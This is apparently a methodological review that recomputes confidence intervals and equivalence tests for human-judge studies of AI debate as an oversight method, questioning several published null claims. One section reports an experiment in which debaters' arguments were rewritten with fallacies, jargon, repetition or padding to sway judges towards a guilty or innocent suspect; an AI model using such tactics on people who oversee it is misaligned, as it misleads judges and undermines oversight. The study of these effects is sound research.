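Most human-judge studies of debate do not report a confidence interval for the differences they describe, but they usually report enough numbers to calculate one. The calculations below use equivalence bounds of ±5 points, half of debate's 10-point gain over consultancy in the two best-known experiments. A 90% interval entirely inside the bounds shows a negligible difference, and a 95% interval above zero shows a gain. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations treat judgments as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

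### Arguments added to quotations

The largest collection of human judgments comes from the study that preceded the two-turn experiment. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about long stories. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The researchers gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers.

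All the workers could open the full story. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also saw the quotations for both answers, and in the third they saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question twice. The released data cover 1,472 questions, or 4,416 judgments per condition, about nine times as many as in each arm of the main human experiment by Khan and colleagues.

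Parrish and colleagues conclude that their set-up had "little to no effect on accuracy". Their evidence is a chart of how many workers answered each question correctly, with no interval or significance test for the difference between conditions. An appendix gives accuracies for three groups of questions, based on whether the researchers chose the wrong answer because it had tempted hurried readers, because readers of the whole story considered it the best decoy, or for both reasons.

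| The wrong answer had | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments | Effect of the arguments (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted hurried readers and been the best decoy | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% | −1.6 |
| Tempted hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% | −2.8 |
| Been the best decoy only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% | −4.6 |

The first row covers about half of the questions. Adding arguments lowered overall accuracy by 2.2 to 3.1 points, depending on how the remaining questions are split between the other two rows.

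The simple standard error is 0.95 points, but each worker made about 23 judgments per condition, so differences in skill matter. A worker's accuracy with quotations alone was only weakly related to the same worker's accuracy with arguments added (a correlation of 0.15), so little of this skill cancels out. If two judgments by one worker in the same condition have a correlation of 0.10, then

design effect = (1 + 21.8 × 0.10) × (1 − 0.15) = 2.7

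and the standard error is 1.6 points. Starting from the smaller loss, the highest plausible gain is −2.2 + 1.645 × 1.6 = +0.4 points. The non-superiority test therefore passes easily at 5 points and would pass even at 1 point. Starting from the larger loss, the lower limit is −3.1 − 2.6 = −5.7 points, so full equivalence at ±5 is not certain. The arguments may have done some harm.

Quotations alone also served as a positive control in this experiment. They raised accuracy by between 4.6 and 7.6 points over the story alone, so the judges were paying enough attention to benefit from useful help. The time limit seems unlikely to have hidden a benefit from the arguments, even though arguments take time to read and the researchers counted unanswered questions as wrong. The median worker finished in 57 seconds with arguments and 54 without, and in pilot sessions limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds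 gave almost the same accuracy.

Distrust may have contributed more. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had begun to ignore them after finding them misleading. If the same share of all the workers (23%) did so, the effect on the rest would be about 1.3 times the measured effect, and its upper limit would still be below 1 point.

The claim that arguments do not help is therefore well supported, as long as the baseline is quotations. Quotations and arguments together raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.5 points over the story alone. The quotations baseline is unusually demanding, since in most later experiments the judge could not see the story and depended on the debaters for quotations. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they separated the quotations from the arguments in debates shown to an AI judge. The judge was most accurate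 with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone.

The title of the single-turn study says that this kind of debate "does not help", but the discussion calls the experiment limited in scope and suggests that debate may need several turns, because neither writer in this experiment could answer the other's argument.

### Does it help to let the judge ask questions?

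Khan and colleagues report, as one of their numbered findings, that more interaction by the judge "does not improve accuracy". Accuracy was 88% both in interactive debates and in static ones, where the judge only read a finished transcript.

With about 238 judgments per format, the 90% interval of ±4.9 points barely fits inside ±5, and the equivalence test is significant at p = 0.047. But the same 21 judges made all these judgments. If two judgments by the same judge have a correlation of 0.05 within a format and 0.04 between formats, the design effect is 1.06 and the p-value rises to 0.052. Whether the result is "negligible" or "inconclusive" therefore depends on a correlation that nobody has measured precisely.

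Even if the results clearly passed the equivalence test, interaction could still have a useful effect. Judges who read the whole text would probably score between 89% and 98% on these questions, so interaction could add at most about 10 points to static debate. A gain of 4 points would remove a third of the judges' mistakes. Because static debate already works well, an equivalence bound of 2 or 3 points would be more sensible, but this experiment is too small to test it.

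The same data provide little evidence that debate's advantage over consultancy differs between static and interactive sessions, even though the p-values differ widely. Debate beat consultancy in both formats, with p = 0.001 for static sessions and p = 0.048 for interactive ones. If both tests were two-sided, these p-values correspond to gains of 3.29 and 1.98 standard errors. If the two standard errors are roughly equal, the difference between the gains is (3.29 − 1.98)/√2 = 0.93 times its own standard error, which gives p = 0.35.

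### Significant in one group and not in the other

Researchers often make this mistake when they split their judges into groups. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared 34 judges who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 with 34 who were sceptical of it, all selected from 650 candidates. They assessed claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o as the expert in both.

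| Judges' beliefs | Final accuracy, debate | Final accuracy, consultancy | Debate's advantage (points) | 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 71.1% of 232 | 55.9% of 227 | 15.2 | +7.9 to +22.5 |
| Sceptical | 69.0% of 216 | 64.3% of 221 | 4.7 | −2.7 to +12.1 |

The text reports p below 0.01 for mainstream judges and p = 0.2 for sceptical ones. A figure caption gives p below 0.01 for the sceptical judges too, but this seems to be an error, since the simple calculation gives 0.29. The introduction describes debate's benefits as greatest among people with mainstream beliefs.

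A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. To find out, researchers have to test the difference between the two gains directly:

difference = 15.2 − 4.7 = 10.4 points, before rounding

standard error = √(4.4² + 4.5²) = 6.3 points

The p-value is 0.10, and the 95% interval runs from −2.0 to +22.8 points. The researchers also ran a better version of this test, a mixed-effects model that allows for repeated judgments by the same person, and found p = 0.13. So they write that debate "may equalize" performance across the two groups, but the heading of that passage omits "may". After debates, mainstream judges were 2.1 points more accurate than sceptical ones, with a 90% interval from −5.0 to +9.3, so the data do not establish equal performance either.

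Comparing the judges' answers before and after debate shows this even more clearly. The study reports how many judges changed their minds and how accuracy changed, which is enough to calculate the paired counts. Mainstream judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 36 debates and from right to wrong in 20. For sceptical judges, the counts were 38 and 23.

| Judges' beliefs | Before the debate | After the debate | Gain (points) | p |
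|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 6.9 | 0.03 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 6.9 | 0.055 |

*The gains come from the counts, so they can differ slightly from the rounded percentages.*

Judges with mainstream beliefs and sceptical judges gained the same amount, but only the mainstream judges' gain is significant at the 5% level. This is because slightly fewer of them changed their answers, which made the estimate of their gain a little more precise. A researcher who relied on significance alone would report that debate corrects people with mainstream beliefs but not sceptics.

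The contrast between 15.2 and 4.7 points therefore comes from consultancy, where mainstream judges became 7.5 points less accurate and sceptical judges became 5.0 points more accurate. The difference between those changes has a p-value of about 0.03, without correcting for repeated judges or the number of comparisons. If the difference is real, having a single adviser is worse for the accuracy of people with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics' accuracy, while debate helps both groups about equally compared with their own earlier answers.

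Among sceptical judges, debate's estimated advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points, but the true figure could be anything from a small loss to 12 points, so this comparison is inconclusive. The abstract says that debate helps these judges "move toward accurate views" and gives 4.7 points as the size of the improvement, but their improvement over their earlier answers was 6.9 points.

### One small experiment, several comparisons

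Carro and colleagues report as their first finding that debate improves accuracy, "whereas consultancy does not". Of their participants, 92 read a debate and 80 had a consultancy, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert in both cases. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% in the consultancy group.

The report on judges' changed answers again gives paired counts. In debates, 19 answers changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. In consultancy, 16 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so judges changed their answers more often but with no net gain in accuracy.

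| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% interval (points) | p, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, after minus before | +16.3 | +6.6 to +26.0 | 0.002 |
| Consultancy, after minus before | −2.5 | −16.8 to +11.8 | 0.73 |
| Debate minus consultancy, final accuracy | +8.9 | −6.0 to +23.8 | 0.24 |
| The same, adjusted for earlier answers | +12.4 | −1.8 to +26.6 | 0.09 |
| Debate minus consultancy, change in accuracy | +18.8 | +1.6 to +36.0 | 0.03 |

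The first row shows a gain that stays significant after the researchers' correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). The second row does not show that consultancy leaves accuracy unchanged, because with 80 people, consultancy could have raised or lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

The last three rows all compare debate with consultancy directly, but their results differ because the two groups started 10 points apart. Comparing final accuracies ignores this gap. Subtracting each group's starting accuracy removes the whole gap, which overcorrects if part of it was luck that would have disappeared anyway. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer corrects for the gap only to the extent that earlier answers predict later ones. In these data, people who were right beforehand were about 36 points more likely to be right afterwards than people who were wrong, so the adjustment adds 0.36 ×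 10 = 3.6 points to the difference in final accuracy.

The adjusted estimate of 12.4 points is probably the best of the three. It suggests a substantial advantage for debate, but the interval includes zero. This result is not evidence that debate and consultancy are equally good, because with a standard error of 7.2 points, the experiment could not have passed an equivalence test at ±5 or even ±10 points, whatever difference it found.

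The comparison also depends on the two groups being alike in other ways. The researchers ran the conditions as separate surveys and paid an average of £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. They excluded people who finished too quickly or failed an attention check placed after the debate or consultancy. Across the five experiments, they recruited about 690 people and kept 507. If these exclusions removed a larger share of the careless judges from one condition than from the other, the remaining groups would differ in attentiveness.

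### The people who read a debate in the other conditions

Judges read a debate and then answered alone in the debate condition and in two further experiments by Carro and colleagues. In those two experiments, they then discussed their answer, either with other people or with two AI models.

| Experiment | Judges | Before | After the debate | Gain (points) | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 16.3 | 0.028 |
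| Before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 11.0 | 0.118 |
| Before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 3.8 | 1.0 |

One of the three gains is significant and two are not, but the reported p-values include a correction for multiple tests, which exaggerates how different the results are. A direct test of whether the gains differ gives p = 0.23. Since the judges had done the same task up to this point, it makes sense to combine the three results. Of the 324 judges, 58 changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a gain of 10.2 points (95% interval +4.8 to +15.6).

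This is better evidence for debate than the headline result, because it comes from more than three times as many people and does not depend on the group that happened to start at 41.3%. The gain is also smaller than 16.3 points. The comparison is still with the judges' own earlier answers, and there was no control group that answered twice without reading anything.

The researchers' conclusion that deliberation gives "no accuracy benefit beyond that of debate" is one of the few null claims that the data nearly support. Judges' accuracy was 63.0% before they talked to other people and 62.2% afterwards. Only 13 of the 127 judges changed their answers, 6 from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. At the 5% level, Tango's method, which suits paired data with few changes, rules out a gain of 5 points or more (p = 0.03) but not a loss of 5 points or more (p = 0.08).

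The non-superiority test therefore passes if the judges are treated as independent. But they talked in groups of two to four, and people in the same conversation tend to shift their judgments in similar ways. A design effect of 1.3, which groups of three with a within-group correlation of 0.15 would produce, would make the test fail. Carro and colleagues accounted for this grouping when they tested for a change, and a test against the 5-point bound should too.

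### An interval that cannot show transfer

In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then answer a question about an aircraft accident in 2000. A debate that corrected a general misconception, such as the belief that supersonic aircraft never existed, should help with both questions.

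These judges were right 58.4% of the time on the related question, compared with 57.6% for judges who answered the question they had read about. The difference is −0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −15.0 to +13.3. Carro and colleagues describe the interval as wide and centred on zero, and take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over.

That claim needs an equivalence test. The 90% interval runs from about −12.7 to +11.0 points, so the test would pass only with bounds of almost ±13 points. A wide interval is weak evidence of equivalence even when it is centred near zero. With a tenth as many people and the same percentages, the interval would have had the same centre but been about three times as wide.

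Before the debate, these 89 people were right 50.6% of the time. If the debate had taught them nothing about the related question, they would probably have stayed near that level, 7 points below the other group's 57.6%. A 7-point difference lies well inside the published interval, so the interval is compatible with both complete transfer and no transfer.

A more direct test in the study compares the 58.4% accuracy with guessing. The 95% interval, which accounts for many questions sharing a topic, runs from 49% to 67%, so people may have learned something useful about the related question, or nothing. In the abstract, the researchers mention testing for transfer but give no result. In the introduction, they write that the benefit "transfers across related subtopics" and report a p-value of 1.0 in the same sentence.

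A better design would give some judges a debate on an unrelated topic before they answered the same questions. If accuracy was about 50% in that group and 58% after a related debate, detecting the 8-point difference with 80% power would take about 600 judges per group. Showing that accuracy improves as much on the related question as on the debated one, to within 5 points, would take about 1,700 per group, because answers vary more when accuracy is near 50% than when it is near 80%.

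### Results reported as inconclusive

Researchers sometimes describe a non-significant result correctly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied whether dishonest styles of argument can sway a judge. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, with one model accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: repeatedly returning to the side's opening account, using logical fallacies, adding professional jargon, or padding the text. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the guilty person.

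This experiment measures how far a rewritten argument moved judges towards the side that used it. It has no consultancy or unassisted group, so it does not measure the accuracy gain from debate.

| Style of argument | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to the opening account | 9.2 | −2.4 to +20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to +18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to +17.8 |
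| Padding | 11.1 | −0.8 to +22.3 |
| All four combined | 8.6 | +2.9 to +14.2 |

The combined result for the four styles is significant (p = 0.002), but none has a significant effect on its own. Liu and colleagues write that there is not enough evidence to establish an effect for any single style, because only 72 to 76 people saw each one. Reading each result as "no effect" would imply that judges can resist all four styles, which the combined result contradicts.

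The test for any difference in effectiveness among the four styles gives p = 0.956. The paper calls this result inconclusive, rather than proof that all four are equally effective, because the differences are small compared with their uncertainty. The largest observed difference, between padding and fallacies, is 4.0 points. Its 90% interval runs from about −9 to +17 points, calculated from the published standard errors and ignoring the comparison group that all the estimates share. Padding could be much more effective than fallacies, or somewhat less effective.

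The appendix is less consistent. It states that familiarity with a style of argument "had no effect" on whether judges followed it, based on an odds ratio of 1.00 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). The researchers measured familiarity on a seven-point scale. If the ratio is for a single point, as it is in their analysis of confidence, the interval for the six-point difference between the ends of the scale runs from 0.87⁶ = 0.43 to 1.14⁶ = 2.2. The most familiar judges could have less than half the odds of following the manipulation as the least familiar, or more than twice the odds.

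The same appendix describes judges who noticed that a debate contained biased arguments as "no more accurate" than the others. They were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 48.1% for the others. The difference is 6.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −3.4 to +15.8, so judges who noticed the bias may have been considerably more accurate.

These slips concern side questions, and the main text gets the harder cases right without an equivalence test. The researchers printed the intervals and claimed no more than they supported. Readers who want to apply a 5-point bound can use the printed intervals.

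### A power analysis for a different question

The abstract of Recchia and colleagues reports "no overall advantage" for the methods they tested. In the first of their two studies, only half of the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to GPT-4. Two of the eight hypotheses in the study plan predict that reading both arguments would help, by raising either accuracy or the probability that participants gave to the right answer. None of the eight states how small a difference would have to be for the two groups to count as equally accurate.

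The researchers calculated in advance that 192 participants would give them an 85% chance of detecting a small effect, 0.2 standard deviations, when comparing all the participants' accuracy after talking to the model with the accuracy of the model alone. The comparison between the two groups has only about 96 people on each side, so its standard error is twice as large. The same sample therefore has an 85% chance of detecting a difference between groups only if that difference is about 0.4 standard deviations.

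Despite the power analysis, failing to find an advantage between the two groups does not show that any advantage is small. The interval for that comparison determines whether "no overall advantage" means a negligible difference or an inconclusive result.

### The claims side by side

None of the other five studies reports an equivalence or non-inferiority test in its main text, or uses a region of practical equivalence or a Bayes factor to support a claim of no difference. The table below shows which null claims hold with equivalence bounds of ±5 points.

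| Study | Comparison | Difference and 90% interval (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (single-turn) | Arguments added to quotations | −2.2 to −3.1 (about −6 to 0) | Any gain is negligible; a loss of 5 is not quite ruled out |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate against consultancy | +10 (+6 to +14) | Gain |
| Khan and colleagues | Interactive against static debate | 0 (−4.9 to +4.9) | Borderline between negligible and inconclusive |
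| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate against consultancy, mainstream judges | +15.2 (+7.9 to +22.5) | Gain |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate against consultancy, sceptical judges | +4.7 (−2.7 to +12.1) | Inconclusive |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Mainstream advantage minus sceptical advantage | +10.4 (0.0 to +20.8) | Inconclusive |
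| Carro and colleagues | Debate against earlier answers, all 324 judges | +10.2 (+5.7 to +14.7) | Gain |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate against consultancy, final accuracy | +8.9 (−3.6 to +21.4) | Inconclusive |
| Carro and colleagues | Debated question against related question | −0.8 (−12.7 to +11.0) | Inconclusive |
| Carro and colleagues | After discussion against before it | −0.8 (−5.5 to +3.9) | Any gain is negligible, if judges in a group are nearly independent |
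| Liu and colleagues | Padding against fallacies, shift in verdicts | +4.0 (−9 to +17) | Inconclusive, as the researchers reported |

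## Why human-judge studies have rarely tested for equivalence

No one seems to have asked debate researchers why they rarely run equivalence tests on human judges' answers, so one has to infer the reasons from their papers and from what researchers do in other fields. People doing similar research use these tests, so unfamiliarity with them seems an unlikely reason.

### The same habit in economics and psychology

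For *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald collected 279 claims of no effect that rested on non-significant results, from the abstracts of 158 articles published in five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2023. In 203 of the claims (73%), economists stated that there was no effect or difference, without mentioning statistical significance, the size of the estimate or a lack of evidence. Only 10 claims were worded as finding no evidence of an effect.

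Fitzgerald then tested 876 estimates behind 135 of these claims, using public data. The equivalence bounds were generous, at 0.2 standard deviations or a correlation of 0.1. Over a quarter of published effects in economics are smaller than a correlation of 0.1. Even so, between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed, depending on the bounds and the method of calculation. Imprecision contributed more to the failures than large estimates did. The abstract of one sleep experiment, with about 400 people in Chennai, reports "no detectable effects" on outcomes including productivity and well-being. Of the estimates behind that claim, 28% failed at 0.2 standard deviations and 71% at a correlation of 0.1.

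These failure rates did not surprise other researchers. Fitzgerald asked 62 social scientists what rate they would accept and what rate they expected. The median acceptable rate was 11% to 13% and the median expected rate was 35% to 38%, so researchers can evidently know about the problem and still tolerate it.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gave psychologists an accessible guide to using TOST with averages, correlations and meta-analyses. But Murphy and colleagues read 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding, including 200 from 2021, and none stated the smallest effect that would matter. They had expected fewer misreadings of such findings in later years, because many people had tried to improve psychologists' statistics. They found no significant change, though this does not rule out an improvement.

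Some other sciences also underuse equivalence tests. *Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026), published in *PNAS*, offers scientists a free online calculator for them. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, describes TOST as established in psychology, medicine and drug regulation but underused in much of the life and natural sciences. Drug companies probably use it because regulators will not accept a non-significant difference as proof of equivalence. Debate researchers have no such regulator, and reviewers seem not to have required equivalence tests.

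### Equivalence tests in nearby research

Researchers in fields close to debate do run equivalence tests on human judgments. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) studied whether translators' ratings of a document depend on its coherence. The translators gave ordinary machine translations an average rating of 86.1 out of 100, and gave documents patched together from the output of several systems 86.9. In a positive control, raters had to say which of two passages was the work of a single translator. They chose the coherent passage 87.3% of the time, so people could see the difference even though the ratings did not reflect it.

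Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed job seekers pairs of AI hiring systems with randomly varied features and asked which they preferred. If people want a right of appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should value that right more when the system makes more mistakes. A rival theory predicts no such increase. The researchers preregistered an equivalence test to check that prediction, because a non-significant change is not evidence of a negligible one.

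*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a group of human annotators agreed with one another as well after GPT-4o mini replaced one of them as before. Fazlija and colleagues used TOST in their study of altered photographs.

| Study | Human judgments | Equivalence bounds | Where the bounds came from | Equivalence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 18,420 ratings | ±3 points out of 100 | The researchers' choice, fixed in advance | Yes |
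| Wang and colleagues | 15,352 choices | ±5 percentage points | The largest change the researchers considered negligible, registered in advance | For three of four main features |
| He and colleagues | Existing film ratings and fact-checks | A fraction of the difference in agreement between two human groups | Normal variation between people | For films, not for fact-checks |
| Fazlija and colleagues | 34,600 ratings | ±0.2 on a five-point scale | Variation in ratings of unaltered photographs | For none of six alteration methods |

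These tests vary in quality. The formula that He and colleagues use treats each computer resample of the data as a new observation, so drawing more resamples can lower the p-value without any new human judgments. Fazlija and colleagues based their bounds on how much average ratings varied in their first three experiments, then applied the bounds to those same experiments. That variation does not show how large a difference would matter.

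The four examples show that some computer scientists who work with human judges know about equivalence testing, though four are too few to show how common it is. Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor explanation for why debate studies as a whole have rarely tested for equivalence, but it is more plausible for the earliest ones, from 2022.

### Null results that nobody planned

All four of these teams set out to examine whether two things were equivalent, whereas debate researchers have mostly looked for a gain. If that explains the lack of equivalence tests, the debate researchers' hypotheses and power analyses should be about gains, and their null results should mostly come from secondary comparisons.

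Michael and colleagues added the GPT-4 sessions late in a study of human debaters. Khan and colleagues compared static and interactive debates as part of an experiment on persuasive AI debaters. Recchia and colleagues predicted that reading arguments for both answers would help, and chose their sample size to detect an effect.

Researchers who did not plan for a null result also have no bound to test it against. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) describes this problem with examples from clinical trials. A narrow bound leaves the test with little power, a wide one makes the claim of equivalence meaningless, and it is unclear how much bias comes from choosing the bound afterwards. A careful researcher might reasonably decide against a late test for these reasons but could still publish a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, which most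 debate researchers have not done.

This explanation fits the two studies by Parrish and colleagues less well. Both titles state that debate does not help, so the null result had become the main finding by the time they wrote the papers, yet they did not test it for equivalence.

Publication pressure may discourage researchers from describing null results precisely. Fitzgerald cites evidence that researchers regard null results as lower in quality and harder to publish. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in which 96% of ordinary psychology articles supported their first hypothesis, against 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. An "inconclusive" result is presumably even harder to publish than a null one. However, there is no direct evidence that publication pressure has had this effect in debate research, and Parrish and colleagues reported their null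 results openly.

### The price of a judgment

A human judgment costs at least $5.40 in wages at the rates Khan and colleagues paid. Wang and colleagues paid job seekers an average of 84 pence for eight choices, so all 15,352 choices cost about £1,600. Testing against a 5-point bound is therefore affordable in a survey of job seekers but expensive in a debate experiment.

Cost explains why few debate studies are large enough to pass an equivalence test at ±5 points, but not why researchers leave out the test once they have the data, since running it is free. If cost were the main obstacle, the largest studies would be the most likely to report a test. Parrish and colleagues ran the largest, a single-turn study that had a good chance of passing at ±5 points even after allowing for repeated workers, but they did not report an equivalence test.

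Researchers can also limit the cost by narrowing a study's scope. Kim and colleagues studied only translations from English to Korean, because covering several languages for the same money would have left too little power to show equivalence. Debate researchers often assign fewer judges to each comparison. Carro and colleagues divided 507 people among five experiments. Even if debate made no difference, a single comparison using all 507 would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of ±10 points less than half the time.

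### No agreed figure for a gain that matters

Debate researchers have made their null claims without saying how large a gain would matter, perhaps because nobody has settled that question. Experience in other fields suggests that settling it wouldn't be enough to get researchers to test for equivalence. Economists and psychologists have long had a conventional figure for a "small" effect, 0.2 standard deviations, and they still neglect equivalence tests.

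Researchers also don't have to wait for agreement. Recchia and colleagues used an effect size of 0.2 standard deviations in their power analysis. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their 5-point bound was a matter of judgment, and reported how their conclusions would change with narrower and wider bounds.

Fitzgerald thinks researchers should survey independent experts or people with a stake in the findings to set the bounds, because researchers who set their own may choose ones that suit their results. Fitzgerald's survey of 62 social scientists, on a website for such questions, took a month. Debate researchers could ask AI developers how large a gain over consultancy would persuade them to adopt debate. The lack of an agreed figure is therefore inconvenient, but it is probably not the main reason the tests are missing.

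### What machine-learning papers usually report

Machine-learning researchers learn to report error bars and p-values. The author checklist at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, includes an item on error bars or other information about statistical significance, but not one on what size of effect would matter. If habit explains the lack of equivalence tests, we would expect debate researchers to test for a difference from zero even when they want to claim there is none.

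Human-judge studies often use quite sophisticated statistical methods. Parrish and colleagues used a repeated-measures analysis of variance in their two-turn study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* uses mixed-effects models, and Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. Each tested the hypothesis that the difference was zero. People who can fit a mixed-effects model could easily run TOST, so lack of skill doesn't explain why equivalence tests are rare.

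However, economists and psychologists have the same habit, so it isn't specific to machine learning. Computing conferences also accept equivalence tests. For example, He and colleagues presented theirs at a conference on information retrieval. Some researchers who use AI judges have begun to report an upper bound on gains they didn't detect, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

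### Blaming the set-up

Debate researchers often attribute a null result to how they ran the experiment. Parrish and colleagues responded to their null result with single-turn debates by trying two turns, and Michael and colleagues attributed theirs to GPT-4's debating or to the instructions they gave it.

Researchers who attribute a result to weak debaters or a poor format may well be right, but they then have little reason to work out how large a gain the result excludes. The papers' discussion sections fit this motive well, but they don't prove it.

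Knowing how large a gain the data rule out would still help researchers decide what to do next. They should change the format or the debaters if the data rule out any useful gain, but they may only need more judges if the result is inconclusive. The single-turn data ruled out even a 1-point gain from adding arguments to quotations, so Parrish and colleagues had good reason to try another format. The GPT-4 data did not rule out a 5-point gain, so running more of the same sessions would have been as reasonable as looking for a better debater.

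I think the most likely explanation is that researchers had not planned for null results and attributed them to the set-up when they occurred. High costs kept the samples small, and nobody objected because researchers generally tested against zero. I infer this from a handful of papers, and asking the researchers would provide better evidence.

### Does a confidence interval make the test unnecessary?

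Equivalence tests are arguably unnecessary if researchers publish confidence intervals. A reader can compare a 90% interval with any equivalence bounds without further calculation. The interval also shows which gains remain plausible, which a p-value for equivalence does not. Liu and colleagues reported their intervals and drew careful conclusions in their main text without an equivalence test.

But an interval does not show how large an effect can be and still count as negligible. Patra and Jha therefore accept an interval as support for a claim of negligibility only when researchers also state the smallest effect that matters. Carro and colleagues, for instance, published a wide interval alongside their claim that debate's benefit carries over to related questions. If they had been required to state a bound first, they would have needed one of almost 13 points, which few readers would have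 accepted as negligible.

Fixing the bound in advance also limits how often researchers dismiss a real gain. Suppose the true gain from debate is 5 points and an experiment measures it with a standard error of 2.4 points, about the precision of the comparison between debate and consultancy in Khan et al. With a fixed 5-point bound, researchers would wrongly call the gain negligible 5% of the time. If they were willing to switch to an 8-point bound after seeing the confidence interval, that error rate would rise to 35%.

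Setting a bound also lets researchers work out, before recruiting anyone, whether the study could exclude a gain that matters. If they plan only to publish an interval, they can stop at any sample size, though a small sample will give a wide interval.

Registering the comparison along with the equivalence bound guards against selective reporting, which makes confidence intervals less reliable. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 medical trials. Among those with p-values between 0.001 and 0.05, about 10% of the 95% confidence intervals excluded the true effect, twice the expected 5%, because trials that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect.

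Researchers who dislike a pass-or-fail verdict can report how much of the interval lies within the bounds. Patra and Jha describe one way to do this, the second-generation p-value, which despite its name is not a probability. It is 1 if the whole interval lies inside the bounds and 0 if the whole interval lies outside. The 95% interval for GPT-4 is 25 points wide, and 20 of those points lie within bounds of ±10, so the value is 0.8. When an interval is more than twice as wide as the region between the bounds, a correction moves the value towards 0.5. With bounds of ±5, the GPT-4 value is 0.5, which means the data are uninformative at that scale. Researchers still need to set the bounds in advance, because the value depends on them.

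Readers can apply a stricter standard when a paper publishes the interval as well as the result of a test against a registered bound. Wang and colleagues found that the value people placed on a right of appeal changed by less than the registered 5 points as mistakes became more common. The equivalence test also passed with a bound of 3 points, so readers who consider 5 points too generous can still accept the finding.
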